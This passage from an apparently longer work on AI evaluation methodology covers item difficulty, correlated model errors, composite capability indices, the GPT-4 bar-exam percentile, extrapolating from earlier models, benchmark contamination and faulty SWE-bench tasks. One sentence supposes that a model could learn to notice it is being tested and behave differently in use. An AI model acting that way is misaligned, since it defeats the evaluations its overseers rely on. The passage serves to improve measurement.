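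Gaps like this are common in published results. Truong and Koyejo give the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming test on which older models attempted 713 or 880 problems while newer ones attempted all 1,055. They note that the results aren't missing at random, because models with complete results tend to be more capable.

### Solve rates and difficulty

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is its solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed across a pool of models. The table gives expected solve rates for two invented items in three pools, with every slope set to 1.

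| Pool (invented) | Abilities | Item A (difficulty −1) | Item B (difficulty 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three older models | −1, 0, 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Three newer models | 1, 2, 3 | 94% | 70% |
| All six | −1 to 3 | 82% | 50% |

Item A has a 70% solve rate in the older pool of models, and item B has the same rate in the newer pool, so a solve rate means little unless the pool is specified. The gap between the two items also shrinks, from 40 points among the older models to 24 among the newer ones. An evaluator who defined "hard" as a solve rate below 50% would classify item B as hard using the older models but not using the newer ones.

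Defenders of item response models reply that a well-fitting one separates an item's difficulty from the pool of models tested. For example, a model of ability 1 might have log-odds of success of 2 on item A and 0 on item B, while a model of ability 3 has log-odds of 4 and 2. The difference between the items is 2 for both models, so either pool gives the same difference in difficulty if it has enough data. Only differences are meaningful, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. To be put on one scale, separate pools must share some models or items.

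The pool of models used to estimate an item's difficulty has to include some that can solve it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks rather than single items. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them. When nearly all the scores are close to zero, the data can show that a benchmark is hard but not how hard.

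### Items that favor one family

The separation also fails if an item is easier for one family of models than for others of equal ability. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. Suppose every model in a pool has an ability of 1. An item has a difficulty of 1 for most of them, but one developer trained its models on something very similar, so the item's difficulty for those models is −1. Those models complete it 88% of the time, and the others 50%.

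If one model in ten comes from that developer, the solve rate is 54% and the estimated difficulty is 0.85. If nine in ten do, the solve rate is 84% and the estimated difficulty is −0.68. An evaluator using the second estimate would predict an 84% chance of success for another company's model with an ability of 1, when its real chance is 50%.

Ho and colleagues found signs of this in real scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its overall capability and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. They consider this weak evidence that the developers optimize for different things.

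To look for such items, an evaluator can compare models from different families that have similar estimated abilities and see which items they succeed on at different rates. If only a few items favor one family, they will stand out. But if most of the benchmark favors one family, the fitting procedure will give that family a higher estimated ability, and the comparison will find few such items. Testing the models on a second benchmark from another source can help.

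### Models that make the same mistakes

Item response models usually assume that, once ability and difficulty are known, one model's failure on an item provides no further information about whether another will fail. Models that share training data or design may break this assumption. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

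Assuming that models choose among wrong answers at random underestimates how often they would agree by chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and independent test-takers would often choose the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used the other models' answers to allow for this. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and calculated how far each pair's shared wrong answers exceeded chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. They measured how different two models were by compressing their answers to unrelated open-ended questions to see how much structure the answers shared. The average excess was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar.

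Their baseline doesn't account for some questions being harder for all models, so question difficulty, which an item response model would include, could explain part of this excess. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs is harder to explain by difficulty, because Tieman and Markou found the association on all ten benchmarks after controlling for the models' accuracy, though it was modest (average rank correlation −0.22).

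Correlation between models limits how much an evaluator can learn about an item from a pool of them. The earlier formula for clustered items also works for models, with m as the number of models and r as the correlation that remains after allowing for difficulty. With 22 models and r = 0.2, the variance is 1 + 21 × 0.2 = 5.2 times what it would be if the models were independent, so the pool is worth about four independent models. This matters for a claim about how hard the item is for AI models in general, but not if the evaluator only wants to know how hard it was for those 22.

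Agreement between models is also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the error variance by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

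Shared mistakes also affect marking. Kim and colleagues found that when one model judged others by comparing their answers with its own, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. When a model had made the same mistake as the judge, the judge marked the wrong answer as correct.

### Whose difficulty a pool measures

Question difficulty estimated from models' results can differ from difficulty for people, even when the models are varied and independent. NIST estimated the difficulty of GPQA-Diamond's science questions from 22 models and found that the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Questions labeled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert had nearly the same median estimated difficulty. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions.

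NIST offers two explanations. People and models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Evaluators can't tell which is right from the model results alone. They would also need timed or scored attempts by human experts on the same questions. Until someone collects those, evaluators shouldn't describe a model's 80% score on the "expert" questions as success at expert-level difficulty without explaining where the label comes from.

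Researchers can choose a pool of models to suit the claim they want to make. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, used one pool of small language models with varied designs and training data and another of related models trained on identical data. The first pool suits claims about difficulty for models in general, and the second claims about difficulty given certain training data. With both pools, difficulty was only loosely related to how much human annotators disagreed about the right answer.

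### Composite indices

A composite index combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the formula above to whole benchmarks instead of single items, and jointly estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI anchors it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

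Converting an ECI value into a success rate requires a specific benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. The expected scores below come from Epoch AI.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Moving from 140 to 150 adds 20 points on one benchmark and 47 on the other. A user whose work resembles neither benchmark can't infer from that increase how much reliability will change on their own tasks.

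The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues, whose statistical framework the index uses, acknowledge that this is false but assume it for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well for some purposes. Their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Hardy and colleagues similarly found that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks instead of one raised the projected consistency of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75.

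The assumption is more of a problem for users with specialized work. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a general ECI of 155 that performs on mathematics benchmarks like a model with a general ECI of 160, so its mathematics ECI is 160. For a hypothetical mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1, the general index predicts a score of 50% and the mathematics index predicts 62%. Someone who wants the model for mathematics should use the mathematics index or, preferably, the model's results on tasks like their own.

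### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A percentile that compares a model with people instead of other models also depends on the comparison group. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said the model had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives the score as 297, well above the 273 that Arizona requires. According to Fast Company Middle East, bar exam results don't come with percentiles, so someone had to choose a group of test-takers to compare GPT-4 with.

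Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the model's reported 90th-percentile score to a comparison with people who sat the February exam in Illinois. Many of them had failed in July and were trying again, and they scored much lower than test-takers in general.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | near 90th percentile | – |
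| July test-takers | 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 42nd |

The July figures are from Tech Brew (2024), and those for first-time takers are from the abstract, as quoted in Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024). GPT-4's percentile must be lower still among people who passed, because everyone who failed scored below it. For example, if 25 of every 100 first-time takers had failed, 37 of the 75 who passed would have scored below GPT-4, putting it at about the 49th percentile.

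Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Martínez told a legal audience the best comparison is with first-time takers, or with people who passed if the question is how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. The researchers who originally tested GPT-4 rejected an earlier version of his analysis, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The choice of group doesn't affect whether 297 is a passing score in Arizona. Neither a comparison with other test takers nor a passing score shows how often GPT-4 would have handled a client's case correctly, because representing clients involves different tasks from taking an exam.

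### Comparisons and fixed standards

Comparing a system with other models makes sense when the decision is a choice between them. An insurer picking one of three assistants can run all three on the same emails and compare the results. Errors that affect all three equally, such as a slightly too strict marking rule, mostly cancel out. Comparisons also suit researchers who track progress or want to predict how a future model will perform. In each case, the comparison group should contain the systems the decision is about, in the configurations people would use.

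A fixed standard is better than a ranking for deciding whether a system is good enough. An insurer that can tolerate one wrong reply in twenty, for example, needs an assistant that is right at least 95% of the time. The best of ten assistants may fall short of that at 88%, while in a stronger group all ten may pass, with the lowest at 96%. A new release from another company can also change an assistant's rank without changing how often it is right.

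The standard may come from a comparison with people. If the insurer's staff currently get 93% of replies right, that is a reasonable minimum for the assistant, because the staff would otherwise write the replies. The insurer should test the staff and the assistant on the same mix of emails with the same marking rule, or it will repeat the mistake with the February test-takers.

Checking whether a system meets a standard usually takes more evidence than ranking it against others. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less consistent than rankings on every benchmark they analyzed, since a change that makes all the tasks harder lowers every score without changing the order. The insurer could therefore use a small shared test to drop the weakest assistants, then spend most of its budget testing whether the best one or two reach 95% on its own emails.

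## Predicting a new model's performance from earlier models

A new model usually has benchmark scores but no record in use at release, so people making decisions about it tend to rely on earlier models. Suppose earlier models that scored about 80% on a benchmark completed about 60% of a company's tasks. The new model also scores 80%, so the company expects it to complete about 60%. This is another statistical syllogism, but its reference class consists of models rather than tasks, and the prediction can change a lot depending on which earlier models the company includes.

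### Choosing the class of earlier models

The widest reference class is all deep learning models, including language models, image classifiers and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. A narrower class contains models trained with one method, such as rewarding a model for each successful attempt at a task. A model family, which is a series of models that one developer builds with much the same data and methods, is usually narrower still. The narrowest class contains only the new model, so it provides no data until someone tries the model on real work.

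These classes nest inside one another only while a developer keeps the same training method. If the developer changes it, the new model shares a family with some earlier models and a training method with others. Figures for the two classes don't determine what to expect from a model that belongs to both, which is the problem Venn illustrated with a consumptive Englishman in Madeira.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) notes that models in the same family share training data, a tokenizer, and a post-training recipe. They also tend to make similar kinds of mistakes. *CritICL* (2026) ranked kinds of mistakes by how common they were in weak and strong models of the same family. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.91 for the Qwen family and 0.88 for Llama. But halving every error rate would leave the ranking unchanged, so an earlier model may be a better guide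 to which mistakes to look for in a new model than to how many to expect.

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) tried to predict benchmark scores for models that all derived from Qwen 2.5-7B, a small language model. Predictions made by averaging the scores of a model's relatives had a correlation of only 0.37 with the actual overall scores. A method that also used patterns across the whole table of results reached 0.72. Averaging did worst on following instructions (0.18) and better on specialized knowledge, which models seem to inherit more directly from their parents. So even a very narrow reference class can give poor predictions if later training changes the ability being measured.

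### Duede's argument against track records

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that neither the record of deep learning in general nor the record of a specific model is enough to justify scientists' reliance on a model, and gives separate reasons for each.

To judge how well models have done in general, we would need the ratio of successes to failures across all scientific uses, but nobody has a list of the many failed attempts to train a working model. For example, if 200 teams each trained a model and 50 of the models worked, the true success rate would be 25%. If the teams then published 45 of the working models and 5 of the others, the published success rate would be 90%. Duede adds that the hidden failures shouldn't count against a particular good model, because scientists judge a model by its own accuracy.

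A commercial model family has fewer unreported models, since its releases are public. But a company's own log can still be missing models, such as those it dropped after a bad first week, if it keeps figures only for the models the company went on using.

A specific model's record usually means its accuracy on test data it did not see in training. Duede's first objection is underspecification, which means that the same training process can produce many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently in use. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model from different random starting points. All five score 80% on the benchmark, but they complete between 45% and 65% of tasks in use. The released version's performance in use is little help in predicting where in that range the next one will fall. Inspecting the network rarely helps, because researchers can't yet tell from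 it which features of the data a model relies on.

His other objection concerns heavy-tailed inputs. In many fields, each kind of unusual case is rare but unusual cases as a whole are common, so a test set can include many of them and still miss most kinds.

This objection is weaker against an average success rate than against other claims. Each attempt counts as 0 or 1, so its variance can't exceed ¼. A random sample of 1,000 tasks from actual use therefore gives a standard error of at most 1.6 points, however strange the rare tasks are. Heavy tails are a bigger problem when the test tasks didn't come from actual use, or when a few failures cost far more than the rest. Suppose one failure in 1,000 costs $1 million and the others cost $10 each. A log of 100 failures has a 90% chance of containing none of the expensive ones, in which case the average cost per failure would appear to be $10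 instead of about $1,010.

### Replies to Duede

Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but on grounds other than a track record. He also accepts that a model's opacity doesn't matter when people can verify its outputs independently, as a company can when it runs tests on every repaired program. Estimating a success rate requires less than Duede asks for, because either kind of record can be useful evidence of how often a model will succeed without justifying belief in every output.

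Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends a broader answer, computational reliabilism, which counts an algorithm as reliable if it has a propensity to produce true outputs most of the time. Durán's earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, treated reliability as a frequency instead. The change matters for new models because a model has no frequency of success in use on its first day but may already have a propensity to succeed.

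Durán's evidence for this propensity is what he calls reliability indicators, which cover technical performance, the algorithm's fit with established knowledge and expertise, and outside scrutiny such as replication. One technical indicator is a history of successful and failed implementations, because methods that work tend to survive. Well-tried components are therefore some evidence that a new model is reliable, even if the model as a whole has no record.

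Durán also gives an example in which more accuracy would not have helped. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and it scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure. He argues that this result doesn't justify calling anyone a criminal, because no accepted theory of crime supports reading criminality from a face. A series of such classifiers, each more accurate than the last, would have the same defect. Similarly, when a benchmark measures the wrong thing, scores can improve over many models without helping a user predict how reliable the next one will be.

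Computational reliabilism is less helpful when indicators disagree, since Durán leaves open how to weigh them. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the assessment must also consider the people involved and the ethical stakes. The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that a single grave error, such as identifying the wrong person as a criminal suspect, could be reason to stop calling a system reliable even if it barely changed the success rate. Durán responds with conditions designed to prevent such errors.

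Reliabilism is also difficult to apply to a successor model. *Grounds for trust* (2019), an early statement of computational reliabilism, uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup and is still available, the next cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made the first one by luck. A company that switches to a new model has replaced the machine, so this reasoning does not directly apply to the new model.

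In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) take their approach from clinical translation, the process of turning a molecule into a treatment. Doctors often don't know how a drug works, but trials establish at what dose, for which patients and for which outcomes it is useful. Ratti and Zuchowski propose collecting similar information about an AI system, and they call this information a learning ensemble. It covers the conditions under which developers built the system, its measured performance, and its intended function. It gives people reasons to expect adequate results in the original setting and in any new setting within the same boundaries.

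This partly answers the problem of underspecification, because the documentation can show that developers looked for known failures. For example, some systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had relied on differences between data sets in how patients were positioned. But the proposal is mainly about moving one system to a new setting, whereas a company with a new model is replacing the system in an existing setting. The new model is closer to a new drug than to a new group of patients, and a drug company usually can't skip trials just because an earlier drug worked.

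### Two families and two predictions

None of these accounts gives a numerical estimate, so a company that wants one has to fit a line to the results of models it has already used. In this invented example, field success is the share of real bugs that each model fixed without help.

| Model (invented) | Benchmark score | Field success |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50% | 40% |
| A2 | 60% | 41% |
| A3 | 70% | 42% |
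| B1 | 80% | 60% |
| B2 | 85% | 61% |
| B3 | 90% | 62% |

The developer of family A now releases a model that scores 80%. The least-squares line through all six earlier models is 3.4 + 0.657 × score, which predicts field success of about 56%. The line through family A alone is 35 + 0.1 × score, which predicts 43%.

The pooled line explains 85% of the variation in field success, but most of its slope comes from the gap between the families. A ten-point increase in benchmark score goes with a 6.6-point increase in field success on the pooled line, but with only a one-point increase within family A and a two-point increase within family B.

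The company can test both methods on a model whose result it already knows. A line fitted to the five models other than A3 predicts 51% for A3, which is nine points too high. A line through A1 and A2 predicts 42%, which is A3's actual score. This favors the family line, although one successful prediction is weak evidence.

The choice depends on why family B does better in the field. Perhaps its developer trained it on old, badly documented software like the company's own. If the new family A model had no such training, 43% is the better prediction. If developer A has now copied that training, family B's line may be the right one, and it predicts 60% for a score of 80%.

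Field success might instead jump for any model that scores above about 75%, whichever family it belongs to. The company can't tell from these six models, because no family A model scored above 70% and no family B model scored below 80%. It could find out by testing an older family B model that scores 65%. Family B's line predicts that this model would fix 57% of the bugs. If it fixes only about 42%, the jump is the more likely explanation, and the new family A model could fix much more than 43%.

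Testing the new model is more direct. With 100 bugs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so if the true rate is either 43% or 56%, the measured rate will be closer to the correct figure about nine times in ten.

The family line is also less certain than its perfect fit suggests. If each field figure for family A came from 400 bugs, sampling error alone would give the prediction of 43% a 95% range of roughly 36% to 50%. The range is wide because the line is fitted to only three models and the new model's score is beyond all of theirs.

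### Why six related models are fewer than six

A1, A2 and A3 share training data and methods, so whatever makes A1 do worse in the field than its score suggests probably affects the other two as well. Tieman and Markou found a related pattern, in which similar models tend to fail on the same questions. In the invented table, the two families' average field success differs by 20 points, but models within a family differ by at most two points, so the correlation within a family is almost 1. By the formula for clustered items, the variance of the average is then about 1 + (3 − 1) × 1 = 3 times as large as for independent models, so the six models provide about as much information as two independent ones.

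Whether more data would help the company therefore depends on its question. Ten more models from family A would help it estimate family A's line but would hardly help it predict a model from a third developer, because the sample would still contain only two families.

Mixed models can account for similarities among models in the same family. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, gives each family its own starting level and slope, so that accuracy can rise with model size at a different rate in each family. Without these terms, the analysis would treat related results as independent and produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* includes a family term for the same reason, so that a developer with many releases doesn't dominate the estimate. With only two families, though, an evaluator can learn very little about how much families vary, and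 the prediction for a third would depend heavily on the evaluator's prior assumptions.

### How well scores have predicted other results

The best-known evidence for a single line comes from image classification. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data also tended to have higher accuracy on data from other sources. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, the models fell close to a straight line, a pattern that became known as "accuracy on the line".

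Researchers later found exceptions. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) compared 75 models, some trained on images alone and others on images with text. On four sets of unfamiliar images, each type fell on its own line, much like the invented families. Some models trained with text were less accurate than image-only models on familiar images but more accurate on unfamiliar ones. Both types fell on one line when the paper replaced accuracy with the severity of mistakes, so that confusing two breeds of dog counts for less than confusing a dog with a truck.

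Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even have lower accuracy elsewhere when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features. A model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and this does little harm to its accuracy until those features change.

More recent studies use language models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined whether scores on commonsense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks that require understanding what people mean. It tested the predictions by leaving out one model family at a time. This is harder than leaving out a single model, whose close relatives would stay in the data, and it is the right test for someone assessing a new developer's first model. The commonsense scores predicted performance unevenly, and revised versions of the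 benchmarks didn't predict it substantially better than the originals.

*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) had more success by adjusting benchmarks to predict which of two models people preferred. The adjusted benchmarks also worked for larger models not used in the adjustment. But these preferences, like scores on other tests, measure success in real work only indirectly. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* argues that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes in actual use they are supposed to represent. A company with good logs on even a few earlier models may therefore have better evidence for its own purposes than the published studies offer.

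### Progress on accuracy and progress on reliability

People also extrapolate properties other than success rates from one model generation to the next. Rabanser and colleagues tracked agents' consistency between runs, their robustness to small changes, and how well their stated confidence matched their results. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered 14 models, and the current version covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, five times each.

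The combined score for these properties improved more slowly than accuracy over those two years, rising moderately on customer service and barely on the assistant tasks. Newer models were better at matching their overall confidence to their success rate, but on the assistant tasks, some of the newest were worse at identifying which of their own attempts had failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Researchers at Princeton University warned in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that a more accurate model may be no more consistent, robust or well calibrated than its predecessor.

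Part of the lag could come from how the study measures consistency. On the (2p − 1)² measure described earlier, a task that an agent always fails counts as 1 and a task that it completes half the time counts as 0. An agent that improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time therefore gets a lower consistency score. The consistency measure can't explain the weak progress in recognizing failed attempts. The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so the trend might differ with other scaffolds.

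A company that needs consistent results should therefore extrapolate from earlier models' consistency rather than their accuracy. If it cares about pass^8, for example, it should plot pass^8 for each earlier model and test the new model with repeated attempts.

### When a developer argues from the previous model

A developer can use the same inference in a system card, the document that describes a new model and its safety tests. The developer might argue that the previous model caused few serious problems in use, and that the new one should be about as safe because it resembles the previous model and does at least as well on the same tests. This argument is reasonable for a small update that people will use in the same way, but it gets weaker as the model or its surroundings change.

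A change in human review between the old model and the new one is easy to overlook. Suppose the old model handled 10,000 refund requests and made 200 mistakes, but staff checked every decision and caught 180 of them, so only 20 reached customers. The new model makes half as many mistakes, and the company stops checking. Then 100 mistakes reach customers, five times as many as before. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a medical system with a similar problem. It rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of death, because its data came from hospitals that gave such patients extensive treatment. The good outcomes depended on that treatment, so using the ratings to decide who needed less care would have been dangerous.

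Greater capability can also make an old record less relevant. An agent that never deleted a customer's database may have been unable to reach one. In that case, ten thousand jobs without a deletion are no evidence about a successor that can find the password. The same applies when the developer gives the new model more tools or permissions, even if the model has hardly changed. A clean record is better evidence if the old model had many opportunities to cause the harm and didn't, so a developer who relies on such a record should report the number of opportunities as well as the number of jobs.

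A new training method makes predictions from earlier models less reliable because it can change how a model behaves without changing its scores. It could make a model better at noticing that it is being tested, and then equal test results would no longer imply equal behavior in use. Users also often give a better model harder work, and the world itself changes. Buijsman (2023) gives the example of systems that predicted demand for products accurately until the pandemic changed what people bought (*Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*). A successor trained in the same way on the same data would have failed too.

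Developers could check how well this kind of prediction has worked by predicting each earlier release's failure rate from its predecessor's, using only the information available at the time, and comparing the result with the actual rate. Suppose a developer does this for five releases. Four predictions are within two percentage points of the actual rate, but the fifth, for the only release that followed a change of training method, is 12 points too low. If the next model also uses a new method, the average error over all five releases would be misleading. The relevant reference class contains only the fifth release, so the developer should allow for an error of at least 12 points and test the new model much more heavily than a routine update.

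## Checking whether test results carry over to real use

Reweighting and more testing help only if a system succeeds about as often on test tasks as on similar tasks in real use. The success rates may differ if, for instance, the model's training data included the answers or the grading program accepts work that a customer would reject.

### Items seen in training

Developers train language models on text from the web, which often includes benchmark tasks and their solutions. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has memorized a solution can succeed on that task without being able to do others like it. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are in a model's training data, and the model completes 95% of those and 65% of the rest. It scores 80%, but a user with new tasks of the same kind should expect about 65%.

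The clearest sign that a model has been exposed to a benchmark task is output containing details it couldn't have worked out from the task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose hidden tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the instructions didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes roughly when the parameter had appeared, and added it. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.2 was solving 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. It then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. This proves that the models had been exposed to those tasks, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to their scores.

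To estimate how many points contamination adds to a score, an evaluator can compare a model's results on the original items and on reworded versions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked this method on small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark items. Those models scored 19 points higher on the original items than on the reworded ones, after subtracting the gap for the untouched base model. For models trained only on legitimate practice data, the gap was −1 point. The subtraction is necessary because rewording can make items harder for all models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, untouched models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items.

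The method did not catch models trained on the reworded versions themselves, but newly written items did. Fresh items are therefore the better remedy, but only until someone publishes them, so an evaluator has to keep obtaining more. A new batch may also be harder than the old one. Running an older model whose training predates both batches helps separate the effect of difficulty from that of earlier exposure to the items. If that model loses 5 points on the new batch and the latest model loses 12, difficulty probably explains about 5 of the 12.

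### Training aimed at the benchmark

A developer can raise a benchmark score by training a model on many tasks similar to the benchmark's items, without using the items themselves. Much of the gain is ordinary progress, since practice at repairing software makes a model better at it. The higher score misleads users when the gain depends on features peculiar to the benchmark, such as its answer format or its judges' preferences.

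In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. When they raised the share of the site's data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data by early 2025, but the experiment doesn't show how much any company trained on it. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

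Rewording the items won't reveal that a model was trained on a test's format, because it will do just as well on the reworded versions. The evaluator needs another test of the same skill, with tasks from a different source and preferably a different scoring method. Suppose an old model scores 60% on both a famous test and an obscure one, while its successor scores 80% on the famous test and 64% on the obscure one. A user whose tasks resemble neither test shouldn't count on a gain of 20 points.

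### Reporting the best of many variants

Luck can inflate a score even when the items are sound and no model has seen them. Suppose a developer trains several variants of a model, each of which would complete 70% of tasks in the long run. The developer tests each on 400 tasks and publishes only the highest score. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 points, so some variants will score above 70% by chance. If the errors are roughly normal, the expected highest score, in percent, is

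70 + 2.3 × e × √(1 − r)

where e is the expected maximum of that many independent draws from a standard normal distribution and r is the correlation between the variants' errors.

| Variants tested (invented) | Expected best score, r = 0 | Expected best score, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 72.7% | 71.3% |
| 10 | 73.5% | 71.8% |
| 27 | 74.6% | 72.3% |

Any excess over 70% in the table is due to luck. It is smaller when the variants tend to fail the same tasks, because their scores then rise and fall together.

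The last row uses 27 variants because Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested that many on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The site let some companies do this without publishing every score. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish the results of every submitted model and limit each company to, say, three private variants at a time.

Outsiders usually don't know how many hidden variants there were or how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates, for each level of similarity, how many hidden variants there could have been with a published lead still statistically significant. The paper applies this method to 394 leads of one model over the next-ranked model on the Open LLM Leaderboard. 391 of these leads were too small to be statistically significant even if the developer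 had tested only one variant. Correcting for hidden variants matters only for the few leads that pass this simpler check.

A leaderboard produces the same bias without any secret testing, because its top score is the highest of many noisy scores. Xu and colleagues estimated the size of the bias by repeatedly drawing a smaller sample of the tasks, ranking the models on it, and recording how far the top model's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess down to match the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 systems tied for first place at 79.2%, the estimated bias was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated bias in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

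Evaluators can cause the same problem by tuning a system on the items they use to score it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a consistent upward bias across 11 open-weight models when the reported score was the winning variant's tuning score. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing a variant on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. In the invented example, the developer could use 200 tasks to choose a variant and the other 200 to score it. That removes the bias but raises the standard error from 2.3 to 3.2 points.

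### Faulty items

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in about 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, such as a particular function name, so they rejected many correct fixes. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the instructions. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

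Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. The 16% is a minimum, since the audit skipped the tasks that were easy for o3. A test that accepts incomplete repairs makes a task easy, so the audit would have missed most faults of that kind.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

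Adding the share of broken tasks to a model's score would overcorrect, because models can pass broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by one count and 482 by the other. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, but the agents found such tests in only about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69. Unless many tasks had several faults, the model must also have met some requirements that the instructions left out, by guessing well or by remembering the original solution.

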